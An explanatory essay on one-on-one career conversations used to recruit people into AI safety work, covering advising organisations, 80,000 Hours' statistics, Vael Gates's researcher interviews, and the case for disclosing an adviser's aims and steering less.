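# One-on-one career conversations as a way of recruiting people into AI safety

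## What these conversations are and who holds them

A one-on-one is a planned private conversation between an adviser and an advisee. It usually lasts 30 to 60 minutes and takes place in person or by video. People who want more work to go into AI safety hold these conversations to interest newcomers in the field, advise them on their careers and put them in touch with employers. The adviser may be a student who runs a university group, a volunteer, or a paid careers adviser at a non-profit. Some advisees apply, while others get an invitation from someone they have never heard of.

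AI safety is research, policy and supporting work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The field is young and still small. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives free career advice, estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing these risks in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Its 2026 career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* credits part of that growth to public interest in AI and much of it to "fieldbuilding", the deliberate recruiting and training of people for the field. One-on-one career conversations are one form of fieldbuilding, alongside courses, fellowships and conferences.

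Many of these conversations grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its members compare the world's problems to decide which to work on first, a practice called cause prioritisation. An adviser may therefore ask which problem a job should help to solve before asking which job would suit the advisee, whereas a university careers office tends to start with the job.

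### Introductory, mentoring and career conversations

EA groups sort their one-on-ones by what the advisee needs. In an introductory conversation, an organiser welcomes a newcomer, explains what the group does, answers questions and finds out what brought the person there. In a mentoring conversation, an organiser helps an existing member decide what to read, which skills to build or which project to take on. A career conversation covers degrees, jobs and changes of field.

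For a first meeting, an organiser needs to answer common questions easily and make a stranger comfortable, since an awkward hour can put a newcomer off for good. Career advice is more demanding because a good suggestion can redirect decades of work and an unsuitable one can do damage. Guidance for group organisers therefore recommends that those who doubt their readiness seek help before they start. In practice, the kinds of conversation overlap. For example, a student who comes for coffee to hear about a reading group may well hear about a summer fellowship too.

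### The organiser's one-to-one

Community organisers, who build unions, neighbourhood associations and campaigns, held meetings like these long before effective altruism existed. A 2014 manual hosted by the Commons Library, which draws on the work of the organiser Marshall Ganz, outlines a sample recruitment meeting. The organiser states the purpose in the first two minutes, then spends about twenty minutes asking about the other person's values and experience and sharing some of their own story. In the last ten minutes, the organiser makes a "hard ask", a request for a specific commitment such as coming to the team meeting at six or becoming canvass lead. If the person declines, the organiser tries to work out whether they mean "not now", "not that" or "not ever", and accordingly offers another date, offers another task or thanks them.

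EA groups do much of this too. Their leaders meet people in cafés and parks, try to listen at least as much as they talk, and follow up soon afterwards. The manual's regular "maintenance" meetings also look much like mentoring. These similarities don't prove that EA groups took the practice from organisers, and ordinary career counselling is an equally obvious model.

The differences come mostly from what is at stake. An organiser is asking for an evening, or for a volunteer role that the person can drop. A career adviser may be discussing the person's next ten years, and pressing for a commitment after half an hour would be disproportionate, so career calls more often end with introductions and suggested next steps. Career calls are also less even exchanges. Two neighbours in a rent campaign both know the landlord, whereas an adviser usually knows the AI safety job market far better than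 the advisee does. Organisers are also open about recruiting. The manual advises them to mention any planned request for a commitment when setting up the meeting, so that nobody is caught off guard. A career call is described as advice, and whether it is also recruitment depends on who holds it and why.

### Groups, advising organisations and outreach

University and local groups hold the most informal conversations. Harvard has an AI Safety Student Team, and Kairos trains student organisers elsewhere through its Pathfinder Fellowship. Some national groups have made the practice more regular. AI Safety Poland offers a 30-minute video consultation to students, researchers and early-career professionals who fill in an intake form, and covers both international career options and Polish contacts. Such groups can mainly add local knowledge. EA Switzerland, for instance, can quickly introduce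 people to AI safety researchers in Zurich.

These conversations also happen at conferences. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) described a series of one-on-ones, most of them at an EA conference in Oxford that September, and learned something or shifted a view at least slightly in each one.

Advising organisations work at a larger scale and mostly by video. *Advisors*, a directory on AISafety.com, had 19 active entries in March 2026, from staffed non-profits to single volunteers. The largest is 80,000 Hours. Its *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* describes four steps: a ten-minute application, preparation, the call, and sometimes continuing contact. Successif advises mid-career and senior professionals, and its *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* (2025) draws on more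 than 400 sessions with over 200 of them. AI Safety Quest recruits volunteers to hold short "Navigation Calls" with newcomers, and High Impact Professionals supports experienced people through career changes in any cause.

The Career Advising Meta Forum's *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping*, which career advisers compiled in 2025, has rough yearly numbers for several of these services. Some of them cover every cause, so only part of the total concerns AI.

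| Service | Whom it advises | Usual form | Advisees a year (Career Advising Meta Forum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | People at any career stage, with AI risk the priority | One video call | 1,400–1,600 |
| Probably Good | Early- to mid-career people, any cause | One meeting and follow-ups | about 500 |
| Successif | Professionals with at least five years' experience moving into AI safety | Several sessions across the career change | 300–400 |
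| High Impact Professionals | Mid-career and senior people, any cause | Group programme | about 210 (projected for 2025) |
| AI Safety Quest | Newcomers to AI safety | Short call with a volunteer | no estimate |

In unsolicited outreach, the adviser picks the advisee. Machine-learning researchers are the natural targets, because technical AI safety work needs their skills and few of them will come across a student group. Arkose specialised in advising them, but AISafety.com now lists it as inactive. According to its review of the period since 2023, 80,000 Hours had also begun by mid-2025 to offer calls to talented people who might soon contribute to AI safety, without waiting for them to apply. In *Open position*, its spring 2026 advert for new advisers, 80,000 Hours listed running this outreach among the possible duties and said the team hoped to reach more senior people and to find and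 pitch potential founders of organisations.

### How many people 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours publishes the longest run of figures, which shows how far demand has outgrown the supply of advisers. The first two columns of numbers below come from 80,000 Hours, and the last is the ratio between them. This ratio is only a rough guide to an applicant's chances, since some people have more than one call.

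| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

Applications rose tenfold in four years, while calls levelled off after 2022. The organisation spent $4.8 million on advertising and YouTube sponsorships between 2023 and mid-2025, which probably accounts for some of the demand. The number of calls it can hold is limited by its staff.

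The figures for 2025 are less certain. In the same review, 80,000 Hours expected to hold around 1,400 calls that year but also reported that a higher bar for applicants had cut calls by about 20%, and the two are hard to reconcile. The cut looks like the better guide, because in its *Half-year update* for late 2025, 80,000 Hours had four advisers and was aiming for roughly 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026. That is a rate of 1,200 a year, or about six a week for each adviser. The spring advert was for up to three new advisers, each expected to hold 10 to 12 calls a week, so the number of calls may have risen since.

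Because so many people apply, 80,000 Hours now uses software to help sort applications. The organisation built the software using more than 20,000 applications that staff had assessed by hand. If it is highly confident that a staff member would make the same decision as the software, that decision may stand without further human review, though applicants can ask for another look.

Since 2026, people who do not get a call have been able to use a chatbot without applying. *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* (Addison, Luca and Cheng, 2026) introduced the chatbot, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable model, searches the 80,000 Hours job board and remembers earlier conversations. Addison, who wrote the announcement, had seen it give poorly calibrated answers and advised users to discuss its conclusions with a friend or mentor.

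### The 2025 decision to concentrate on AI

80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it researched and promoted careers in many other areas too. In early 2025 it announced that it would now focus its active effort on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Its leaders thought it plausible that companies would build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. They also believed that people could still influence laws and norms for the technology, and that 80,000 Hours could help more people do so. The organisation would keep its existing articles on other causes online but do almost no new research into careers outside AI.

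The change affected advising less than the rest of the organisation, because advisers were already giving priority to people interested in AI risk. Huon Porteous, who runs the advising team, said it would still speak to people considering any of the organisation's top problems, including animal welfare, but would apply a higher bar to applicants whose main interest was not AI. The application has only two substantive questions, and the first is which problems the applicant finds most pressing, so an honest answer can now count against them. By the spring of 2026 the conversations were "largely" about AI safety, with a smaller share on biosecurity, nuclear risk and other areas. Successif had already narrowed its focus in 2023, when it reserved its one-on-one sessions mainly for people in its AI programme and began referring some others elsewhere.

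Some readers of the announcement objected, including people in the field. One commenter who works on AI full time argued that it was too uncertain which cause matters most for a central organisation to commit to only one, especially 80,000 Hours, which attracts people through a general wish to do good. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the staff, conceded that the move could prove a mistake, for instance by losing part of the audience, but wanted organisations to act on what they believed. Both points seem fair. If the staff are right about AI, carrying on as before would have meant giving people advice that the staff no longer thought best. But the commenter's concern still applies, because people who arrive undecided will find an organisation that has largely settled on an answer.

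### Two purposes

A career one-on-one can help the advisee choose well and help fill AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours pursues both goals. On its advising page, it offers to help people evaluate causes and options, introduce them to experts and hiring managers, and suggest next steps. In its 2025 review, it named two broad aims, informing people about careers in AI and "getting people into the roles that help make AGI go well", and placed advising mainly under the second.

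Advising is also in the same department as a headhunting service. In a hiring notice of August 2026, Lucia De Santis wrote that the service had more than 16,000 people in its candidate database and had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter. Roughly half of the people employers eventually hired for such roles had never been in the database, and 80,000 Hours wanted to hire someone to fill that gap. Users of the AI advisor can choose to add their details to the database.

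Fieldbuilders justify their work largely with arithmetic. An hour spent bringing someone into the field may lead to many hours of work by that person, and whoever helps ten people into useful roles can take partial credit for the work of all ten. 80,000 Hours adds that the best people in a field tend to produce far more than their peers, and that employers often see a wide gap between their first and second choices, so a single strong recruit matters a great deal. Conversation also has an advantage over a web page, because an adviser can speak to a journalist, a lawyer and a political staffer in one day and fit the advice to each. As 80,000 Hours acknowledges, the value of recruiting people depends on what they would have done anyway.

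Often the two purposes call for the same conversation. For example, an experienced engineer may already worry about AI but not know who is hiring. An adviser who knows the employers can save that engineer months, and the employer gets a candidate it would have missed. Neither the engineer nor the employer gains from a bad match. Donors pay for the calls because they expect advisees to have more impact, and in a case like this the advisee wants that too.

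Helping the advisee and helping the field conflict over risk. A field with many strong applicants for each post can choose the best, while the rest lose the time and effort they spent trying. Porteous has written that many safety roles are hard to get even with experience, and that some of Porteous's own job searches lost momentum after rejections. An adviser thinking only of the advisee would spend as much time on the odds and a fallback plan as on the opportunity, while one thinking only of the field could reasonably skip the odds and the fallback plan.

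The advisee's interests and the field's can also conflict over which jobs to recommend. Fieldbuilding jobs are hard to fill, and 80,000 Hours would like more people to consider them, including some who now do research. It also says that these jobs have lower median pay than technical ones and count for relatively little outside AI safety. An adviser can recommend such a job in good faith and still be asking the advisee to make a sacrifice for the field's benefit.

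Some advisees care most about a cause other than AI safety. 80,000 Hours does not think that everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI, and someone already committed to animal welfare can expect help with that. According to Addison and colleagues, the AI advisor will look for animal welfare jobs if the user asks for them, and will bring up AI safety if the user asks which cause to choose. Many advisees have not yet chosen a cause. 80,000 Hours encourages people to apply even if they do not know which problem to work on, and in its advert for advisers it said that the goal of their conversations is often "to change how someone thinks about a problem". An adviser's own view of AI can have the most influence on these undecided people.

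## Inviting people and saying what the conversation is for

Advisers mostly find people by collecting names at events, taking applications, or writing to strangers whose work they have seen. The method affects who turns up and how much they know beforehand. Someone who applies to 80,000 Hours has probably read at least part of its website, whereas a researcher who opens an email from a stranger knows little more than what the email says.

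### How advisers find people

Student groups start with whoever comes to their events. Huw Thomas, who wrote a guide to one-on-ones after a year and a half of holding them at EA Oxford, recommends adding a tick box to event sign-up and feedback forms for people who want a chat. EA Oxford's organisers also handed out interest forms at talks and asked people face to face, since they might have no way of reaching someone who had already left. They lent books too, and contacted borrowers the following term to suggest meeting to discuss them.

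These methods reach people who are already curious and have free evenings. Borrowing a book takes more interest than ticking a box, and Thomas suggests that organisers short of time could invite only the people who pick one up. Thomas also advises groups to prioritise engaged members over newcomers, because getting some people fully involved matters more than moving everyone along one step. EA Oxford wrote to each member about three times a year, and about six times if the person came often and wanted to learn more. Prioritising this way makes sense for an organiser with few free hours, but someone who came twice, had doubts and drifted away may never get a conversation about them.

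Applications favour people who already accept much of the argument. On its current application page, *Talk through what's happening in AI*, 80,000 Hours asks for applicants who make social impact a main career goal, know the basics of its approach and are open to the possibility of rapid AI progress. It focuses on people who can "make a big difference soon", which often means those with at least five years of work experience. A year earlier, in *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, it also advertised its help to people who were "just starting out". Students can still apply, but the invitation is now aimed mainly at people with more experience.

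Applicants whose main interest is not AI also face the higher bar that Porteous announced in 2025. Knowing about the bar gives applicants a reason to overstate their interest in AI. Applicants who don't know about it may think they were rejected for lack of ability. Written applications suit people who find it easy to describe their own achievements. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that gender, race and socioeconomic background can affect how easy people find this, and encourages people from under-represented backgrounds to apply.

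Some applicants come through friends. In 2024, 80,000 Hours used its *Advising referral signup* to offer $5,000 career grants to ten of the people who referred two or more friends. A referral counted only if the friend had never spoken to 80,000 Hours before, was invited to a call and attended it. At one point only 11 people had qualified, so the odds of winning were good. A friend who received the link would see a recommendation from someone they trusted, and might not know that taking the call could help that person win money. One reader of the announcement also suspected that the scheme would mainly attract people who had already heard of the free calls and passed them up, and so had less to gain.

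Direct outreach lets the adviser choose people for their skills, whatever they think about AI risk. 80,000 Hours does some of this, and it was Arkose's main method. Arkose held calls with 311 machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025 before closing for lack of money. About two-thirds of its calls came from emails to researchers and industry professionals, and the rest from referrals.

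Cold emails can reach people who would never visit a student group, but few of them reply. Vael Gates, who later founded Arkose, emailed researchers in 2022 about paid interviews and recalled that fewer than 5% of those chosen from conference papers replied. Gates thought the people who did reply were unusually friendly, had the time, and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn the fee.

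### What the adviser knows and the advisee may not

An adviser usually knows things about the conversation that the advisee doesn't. Much of this makes no difference, and most people don't want to read a page of disclosures before meeting for coffee. But some of it could change whether a person comes, what they say and how far they trust the advice.

The most important thing to tell people is probably what outcome the adviser hopes for. Suppose a student plans to work on malaria and the adviser hopes to interest them in AI safety. If the student knows this, they can prepare their reasons for choosing malaria, ask for the best argument against switching, and allow for the adviser's enthusiasm. If they expect only a chat, they may mistake that enthusiasm for a neutral judgement of what they would be good at.

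The EA Oxford guide has a mild version of this problem. Its sample message to existing members proposes a chat about "EA, cause prioritisation, career goals or anything else". Thomas advises the organiser to think about a goal beforehand, find out which arguments about causes the member has not yet considered, and nudge the member towards them. Thomas also warns organisers not to lecture or push ideas, and the purpose is partly to broaden the member's thinking. Still, the organiser has a goal for the meeting that the member may not know about.

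People also treat an invitation as evidence about themselves. A researcher who believes an expert picked them out for their work may conclude that they would do well in AI safety. But the invitation is not evidence of that if the adviser drew their name at random from a list of conference papers. A book loan can mislead in a smaller way, because a student who thinks the group needs the book back may feel obliged to turn up. EA Oxford's organisers did not much mind whether they got their books back, and valued the loan partly because it gave them a reason to write to the borrower.

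Applicants can misread a rejection for similar reasons. 80,000 Hours told applicants on its 2025 advising page that it read every application individually, although its screening software could already decide some applications on its own. The organisation has since removed that statement. Applicants who know that software may have rejected them should be slower to conclude that an expert found them unsuitable.

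Most advisees pay nothing, so someone else covers the cost. 80,000 Hours relies on donors but does not name them on its advising page. Arkose named its funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in an FAQ about its calls. Naming the funder matters most if it also supports the organisations that the adviser recommends, because a recommendation may then reflect the funder's priorities as well as the advisee's needs. Some people would also refuse a call if they knew that a particular foundation or company had paid for it.

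An adviser's idea of success can also affect the advice. 80,000 Hours advertises that 95% of advisees would recommend its calls to a friend and that 76% reported changing their plans to something higher impact. Someone who leaves more confident in an already good plan can count toward the first figure but not the second. If an organisation judges its advisers by changed plans, they have a reason to find fault with an advisee's current plan. However, 80,000 Hours promises to tell people when it thinks they can do more good where they are, so an advisee who knows about the 76% figure can ask what would lead the adviser to say so.

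Finally, the adviser may have influence over jobs and money. 80,000 Hours reports making over 1,500 introductions in a year to hiring managers, funders and possible collaborators. In its 2026 recruitment notice, it gave grantmaking as an example of an area a new adviser might take charge of. Advisees who know about this influence may hide their doubts about AI safety to secure an introduction, while those who don't may mention a weakness they would never bring up with a recruiter. Advisers can reduce both problems by explaining at the start what help is available and whether it depends on the advisee agreeing with them.

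### Vael Gates's invitation to AI researchers

In early 2022 Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, emailed AI researchers and offered them money for an interview. The opening of the email, which Gates later posted online, introduced Gates as a Stanford postdoc studying how "productive and active AI researchers" perceive AI and the future of the field. It then gave two sample questions, one about the largest benefits and risks of AI and one about the attitudes or beliefs the researcher would want colleagues to have. Gates modelled the email on ordinary academic survey requests and did not mention AI safety in it. In the interviews, Gates asked for the researchers' views and also presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous.

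There were 97 interviews in two sets, and only one set was part of an academic study. Gates released the transcripts of the smaller set in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022).

| | Smaller set | Academic study |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 11 | 86 |
| How Gates chose people | Six from conference papers, five for their opinions about safety | All from conference papers |
| Oversight | Not a university project | Under an institutional review board |
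| Payment | Higher | Lower |
| Transcripts | Interviewees agreed to anonymous release | Private at first, though most interviewees later agreed to release |

The wording that Gates posted comes from the smaller set, since Gates contrasts its pay with that of "the main academic study" in the same reply. The academic study probably used much the same email. Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022) advertised a talk about the research with the same two sample questions. In that talk, Gates explained that the first email had left out risks from advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample.

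This is a good reason in a study of opinion. If the email had announced a conversation about the dangers of advanced AI, researchers who already worried about them or wanted to argue might have replied more often, and Gates would have learned little about everyone else. Advance notice could also have affected the answers. When an interviewer asks what worries a researcher most about AI, the answer is more informative if nobody has just suggested one. The email was also accurate, though incomplete, since it mentioned risks and Gates asked the questions in it.

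The objection is that people agreed to give their opinions and then met someone who was also trying to change those opinions. A researcher might happily accept payment to share opinions with a Stanford postdoc for an hour, but decline if they knew the postdoc also wanted to persuade them. Gates was fairly open about this second aim when writing for other fieldbuilders. In the post with the transcripts, Gates recommended them to people planning outreach to AI researchers, compared the interviewer's role with therapy, "which is also about changing beliefs and behaviors", and invited someone to carry on the project. Later, in *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (2023), Maheen Shermohammed and Gates drew lessons for fieldbuilders and cited lasting effects on the interviewees' beliefs as a sign that the interviews had gone well.

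This objection is strongest for the smaller set. The email introduced Gates by university post, so a recipient could easily have assumed that Stanford was overseeing these 11 interviews, though they were not a university project. The academic study, by contrast, was under an institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on people, including what researchers tell participants. Somebody other than the interviewer was therefore responsible for considering the wording, though that does not settle whether it was fair. The sampling argument also fails for the five people Gates picked for their views on safety, since they were not meant to represent researchers in general.

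The interviewees do not seem to have felt tricked, and few seem to have minded much. Shermohammed and Gates report that 95% replied when the project contacted them again. According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, 83 researchers agreed to share anonymised transcripts, and two of the 11 in the smaller set, Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, let Gates publish theirs under their names. Professional researchers are also used to arguing with strangers about their field. But someone who approves of a conversation afterwards has still not had the chance to refuse it beforehand, and agreeing to share a transcript is a separate decision from agreeing to hear a case for AI safety.

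Gates could have told people more and kept most of the scientific benefit. The reason for not mentioning AI risk mostly no longer applies once a researcher has accepted the invitation and answered the opening questions. The interviewer can then explain that the next part consists of arguments about danger from advanced AI, that the interviewer finds some of them convincing, and that the researcher can stop there and still be paid. A few people would leave, and the study would lose their later answers, but letting them choose seems worth that loss.

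An adviser who only wants to recruit people does not need an unbiased sample, so the scientific case for neutral wording does not apply. Gates was later more open about the purpose of such calls. Arkose's *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals* invited people "interested in starting AI safety research" to request a call, and described the organisation's mission as improving the safety of advanced AI systems.

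### Messinger's case for open wording

Chana Messinger, who defended the 2025 change at 80,000 Hours (see the previous section), has also written about unease with EA recruiting in *Transparency for improving weird feelings around community building*. The examples are ordinary group activities. A newcomer may discover that organisers read the introductory talk from a script, recorded a conversation in a spreadsheet, or planned a series of dinners to run from the least strange ideas to the strangest. Messinger had heard of all three, but was more confident in some of the accounts than in others.

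Messinger recommends saying these things aloud, and the post offers rough scripts. Before the standard talk, the organiser explains that many groups use it because it covers the main ideas and caveats. At an early dinner, the organiser tells guests that the group begins with its more conventional ideas and will get to the others later. There is also a script for asking permission to keep notes.

In the boldest script, the organiser admits that it looks bad if people get funding or help only when they seem interested in EA. The organiser then explains that they are working on a particular project and want to find others who are enthusiastic about it, and that someone who discovers it isn't for them has learned something useful. Messinger does not think organisers need to spell out everything, but suggests a "red face test" of whether they would be embarrassed to say what they leave out.

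Stating the purpose of the conversation in the invitation is a good idea and takes little effort. An organiser who is uncomfortable writing "I hope you will consider working on AI safety" should probably think about why. Explaining the purpose early also spares the advisee the unpleasant experience of working it out halfway through.

Messinger acknowledges several of the proposal's limits. The scripts work only if they are true. Using them takes some social skill, including a sense of when being explicit would do more harm than good. Messinger also wrote as an outsider to campus organising and expected transparency to help but not to fix every problem.

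Messinger called transparency a "quick trick". One reader objected to the phrase, pointing out that transparency would not be quick for some people and that, when it works, it works because it isn't a trick. The objection matters because Messinger recommends earnestness partly for being "very powerful", and an organiser could learn to sound frank as one more way of winning people over. Advisees would then become less wary when the organiser admitted to being biased.

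Open wording also doesn't change people's incentives. A student who needs a travel grant and hears that the group prefers to help people who share its aims still has a reason to feign interest, and now knows which aims to profess. The group would have to change how it awards grants to remove that reason. The dinner script has a smaller gap, since guests learn that stranger ideas are coming but not which ones or what the organisers believe. If most of the organisers think AI is the world's most pressing problem, saying so on the first evening would help newcomers judge the series.

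### What professional career counsellors have to disclose

Career counsellors have faced the same questions for longer, and their professional bodies have written rules about them. In its *Code of Ethics* (2024), the National Career Development Association in the United States tells members to get informed consent, which means that clients know enough about the service to choose freely whether to start or continue. Counsellors should explain the service's purposes, goals, methods, limitations, risks and benefits, along with their own qualifications. They should go over both sides' rights and responsibilities before the work begins, in writing and aloud where appropriate, and return to consent as the work continues.

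Some of the other rules fit AI safety one-on-ones surprisingly well:

- Counsellors must know their own values and avoid imposing any that conflict with the client's goals. An adviser can still present the case for AI safety to someone who wants to do the most good and has not chosen a cause. It is harder to justify pressing the case on someone who came for help with a career in animal welfare.
- A counsellor who takes on a new role, for example by enlisting a client as a research participant, must get fresh consent and explain the right to refuse. Gates was not anyone's career counsellor, but the same principle supports telling interviewees when a survey turns into a discussion of arguments for concern.
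- Counsellors may not give or accept commissions when they refer clients for professional services. 80,000 Hours' referral grants went to friends and contacts, whom this rule does not cover. The reason for the rule still applies, because someone who stands to gain from a referral has a motive that the other person should know about.

The codes do not bind student volunteers or most AI safety advisers, and a full consent procedure would be absurd before a half-hour coffee. NBCC, the US certification board for counsellors, advises them in its *Federal Supremacy and Ethics Resource* (2025) to explain the relationship, the scope of the service and the limits of confidentiality at the outset, with or without a formal disclosure statement. In its *Code of Ethics*, the American Counseling Association asks counsellors to use clear and understandable language. A few honest sentences in an invitation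 can cover most of this.

In one respect, though, AI safety advisers have more to explain than counsellors do. NCDA makes the client's dignity and welfare the counsellor's primary responsibility. An adviser whose organisation also wants to fill AI safety jobs has a second aim, and the advisee cannot be expected to guess it. NCDA's list of topics to explain does not mention donors or an interest in where the client ends up working, but the list is open-ended, and both seem to belong under "other pertinent information".

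### Rewriting a coffee invitation

Suppose Ana helps to run a university AI safety group. Last term Sam, a second-year student, borrowed a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and ticked a box asking for a chat. Ana's first draft follows the friendly pattern of the EA Oxford template:

> Hey Sam, how's it going? I'm Ana from the AI safety group. Fancy a coffee or a walk soon to talk about AI, careers or anything else?

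There is nothing dishonest in this, and many students would be pleased to get it. But Sam can't tell whether Ana wants a friend, a book review or a new committee member. As Thomas notes, organisers sometimes worry that such messages look like requests for a date, and Thomas suggests using email because it seems more formal. Stating the purpose should help more:

> Hi Sam, I'm Ana, and I help run the university's AI safety group. You borrowed *Superintelligence* from us last term and ticked the box for a chat. Would you like to meet for half an hour next week? I'd like to hear what you thought of the book and, if you're interested, talk about careers in AI safety. I'm not neutral, as I think advanced AI could do serious harm and I'd like more people to work on preventing that. We're also looking for someone to help with our reading group. I'm a volunteer and no expert on careers, but I know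 two PhD students in the field and can introduce you to them whether or not you agree with me. If you'd rather not meet, there's no need to reply. I won't ask again, and you're welcome at our events either way.

Sam now knows why Ana wrote, what they would discuss and what Ana hopes for. Ana promises that the offer of introductions does not depend on agreement, so Sam has less reason to pretend to agree. Sam can also decline by not replying, which is easier than writing a polite excuse to someone who may be at the next event. If the group has a funder with a stake in the outcome, or Ana gets paid for recruiting people, Ana should add a sentence disclosing that.

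Ana has to mean all of this. If the group writes to everyone each term, as EA Oxford did, Ana must take Sam off the list or drop the promise not to follow up. If the PhD students want to meet only people who have already decided on AI safety, Ana should say so. In a cold email to an established researcher, Ana would also need to explain where the name came from and mention any plan to present arguments about AI risk.

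The second message is much longer, and some people will stop reading. A version for a text message or a busy conference could keep just the essentials: "I'd like to talk about careers in AI safety. I'm hoping to get more people into the field, so I'm not neutral, and it's fine to say no."

Open wording will probably also put some people off. Gates never tested different versions of the 2022 email, so we can't tell from those interviews how many. Some would have disliked the conversation, so declining saves both sides half an hour. Others would have enjoyed it and found it useful, but the words "AI safety" or the mention of recruiting made them wary. Losing them is a real drawback, though the vague version avoids it only by leaving out something that might have made them refuse.

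Someone who receives a message like Ana's first draft can ask for the missing information before accepting, perhaps by writing, "Happy to meet. Is there anything in particular you're hoping will come of it, and why did you think of me?" Before a call with an organisation, they can also ask who funds the organisation and whether the adviser recommends people for jobs or grants.

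## Preparing for the conversation and holding it

Once someone accepts an invitation, the adviser has to decide how much to plan. Most advisers hold semi-scripted conversations, in which they prepare aims, questions or arguments but leave the wording and order free. Planning helps nervous advisers and saves the advisee's time, but it can also lead the adviser to decide the outcome in advance. The conversation then becomes steering, which means guiding someone, openly or not, towards a conclusion or career the adviser already favours.

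### EA Oxford's prepared questions

EA Oxford's organisers worked from Thomas's *Guide to Successful 1-1s* (2018). Thomas later revised it for groups elsewhere and posted the new version on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. Both versions distinguish a newcomer's first conversation from the mentoring conversations that follow.

In a first conversation, the organiser's main job is to be friendly. Thomas tells organisers not to attack the newcomer's views or try to win arguments, because the newcomer will judge the whole movement by the organiser. The organiser also suggests events and reading, corrects misconceptions and talks through objections. To prepare for the objections, Thomas recommends that organisers spend 30 to 60 minutes reading common criticisms of EA and putting the answers into their own words. The prepared questions are easy ones, such as what the newcomer is studying,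 how they heard about EA, and whether anything they've learned so far has particularly interested them. If the newcomer seems keen, the organiser can also ask whether they have thought about which problems are most pressing.

Mentoring conversations are for people who have some experience of the group but, in Thomas's view, should think more about causes before they plan a career. The organiser asks which problems the person considers most urgent for humanity, and why. Thomas prefers this to "have you thought about cause prioritisation", since anyone can say yes to that and move on. Thomas added harder questions to the forum version, such as how to weigh animals' well-being against people's, and how much it matters to help people not yet born. Organisers usually leave careers until later because, according to Thomas, people find it more painful to change a belief once they have built plans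 on it.

The 2018 guide's best-known advice is to "be a signpost - don't teach". The organiser finds out what the person doesn't know, gets them interested in the question, and sends good articles on it afterwards. This suits a student organiser who may be only a few months ahead of the advisee. It also lets the advisee read alone, at their own speed, with nobody watching for a reaction, although the organiser still chooses the articles.

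In the forum version, Thomas adds that open questions allow organisers to "socratically nudge" people towards other points of view. The organiser asks for the person's reasoning, listens for arguments the person hasn't come across, and then asks a question that raises one of them. Thomas wants organisers to look for arguments on both sides, and links to an argument against the claim that the choice of cause could decide 99% of a person's impact.

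However, most of the examples are about moving people towards longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things we can do. The 2018 guide says people are sometimes "stuck" because they don't engage with the arguments for longtermism, or because they don't think cause prioritisation matters much. It calls the organiser "the grease that reduces that friction". Calling these people stuck assumes that they should change their minds, but some may have heard the arguments and found them weak. Neither version has an example of an organiser helping a convinced longtermist take opposing arguments seriously.

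The instructions in the two versions therefore differ a lot in how far they leave the answer to the advisee.

| Instruction | Informs or steers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which problems seem most urgent, and why | Informs | The organiser learns what the person thinks, and any answer will do |
| Make it clear when you are unsure | Informs | The person can judge how far to trust you |
| Correct misconceptions about EA | Informs, if the mistake is factual | A keen organiser can mistake a real objection for a misconception |
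| Send one article on the cause that interests them and one on another cause, and explain why | Mostly informs | The person knows the purpose, though the organiser picks the other cause |
| Nudge people towards arguments they have not met | Either | It depends on whether the organiser looks for gaps on both sides |
| Raise the choice of cause so that you can stress its importance | Steers | The question has a purpose that the person can't see |
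| Treat doubts about longtermism as friction to reduce | Steers | The organiser has already decided where the person should end up |

Organisers can check whether they are steering a student by imagining the same conversation with someone who already agrees with them. An organiser who probes for gaps in the thinking of a student who wants to work on malaria, but congratulates one who wants to work on AI safety, is steering, even if both conversations consist entirely of questions.

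Thomas also advises sticking to questions instead of bluntly disagreeing or arguing for a particular view. This keeps the conversation pleasant, but students may find it harder to challenge the view behind the questions, because it is awkward to object to a question. A student can argue with the statement "I think AI matters more than malaria", but after six questions that all lean the same way, they may only sense that they are being steered.

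### Starting from what the advisee wants

Coaches often use a sequence called TGROW, whose letters stand for topic, goal, reality, options and will. Diabetes UK's *TGROW coaching model* (2024), a one-page table that credits the coaching author John Whitmore, gives a purpose and sample questions for each step. Imagine a software engineer who has booked half an hour with an adviser:

- **Topic.** What do you want to talk about? The engineer is restless at work and has been reading about AI safety.
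- **Goal.** What do you want from this conversation? The engineer would like to decide whether to apply for a fellowship that closes on Friday.
- **Reality.** What is really happening now? The engineer has savings for four months, a partner who can't move city, and one rejected application.
- **Options.** What could you do? The engineer could apply, take an evening course first, ask for security work at the current firm, or drop the idea for a year.
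- **Will.** What will you do? The engineer will talk to the partner tonight and ask a former fellow on Wednesday what the work was like.

The advisee sets the goal, so an adviser who follows the sequence honestly finds out early if the two of them want different conversations. The Local Career Advice Network's *Career 1-1 Framework & Techniques*, a training document for EA group organisers, uses a version without the first letter. It warns that an organiser may be eager to discuss causes with someone who came for concrete advice, which may make the meeting unproductive. It also warns against demanding a precise goal in the first few minutes, since many people only work out what they want as they talk. Its advice on suggestions is to "hold your advice lightly" and accept that the person may not act on it.

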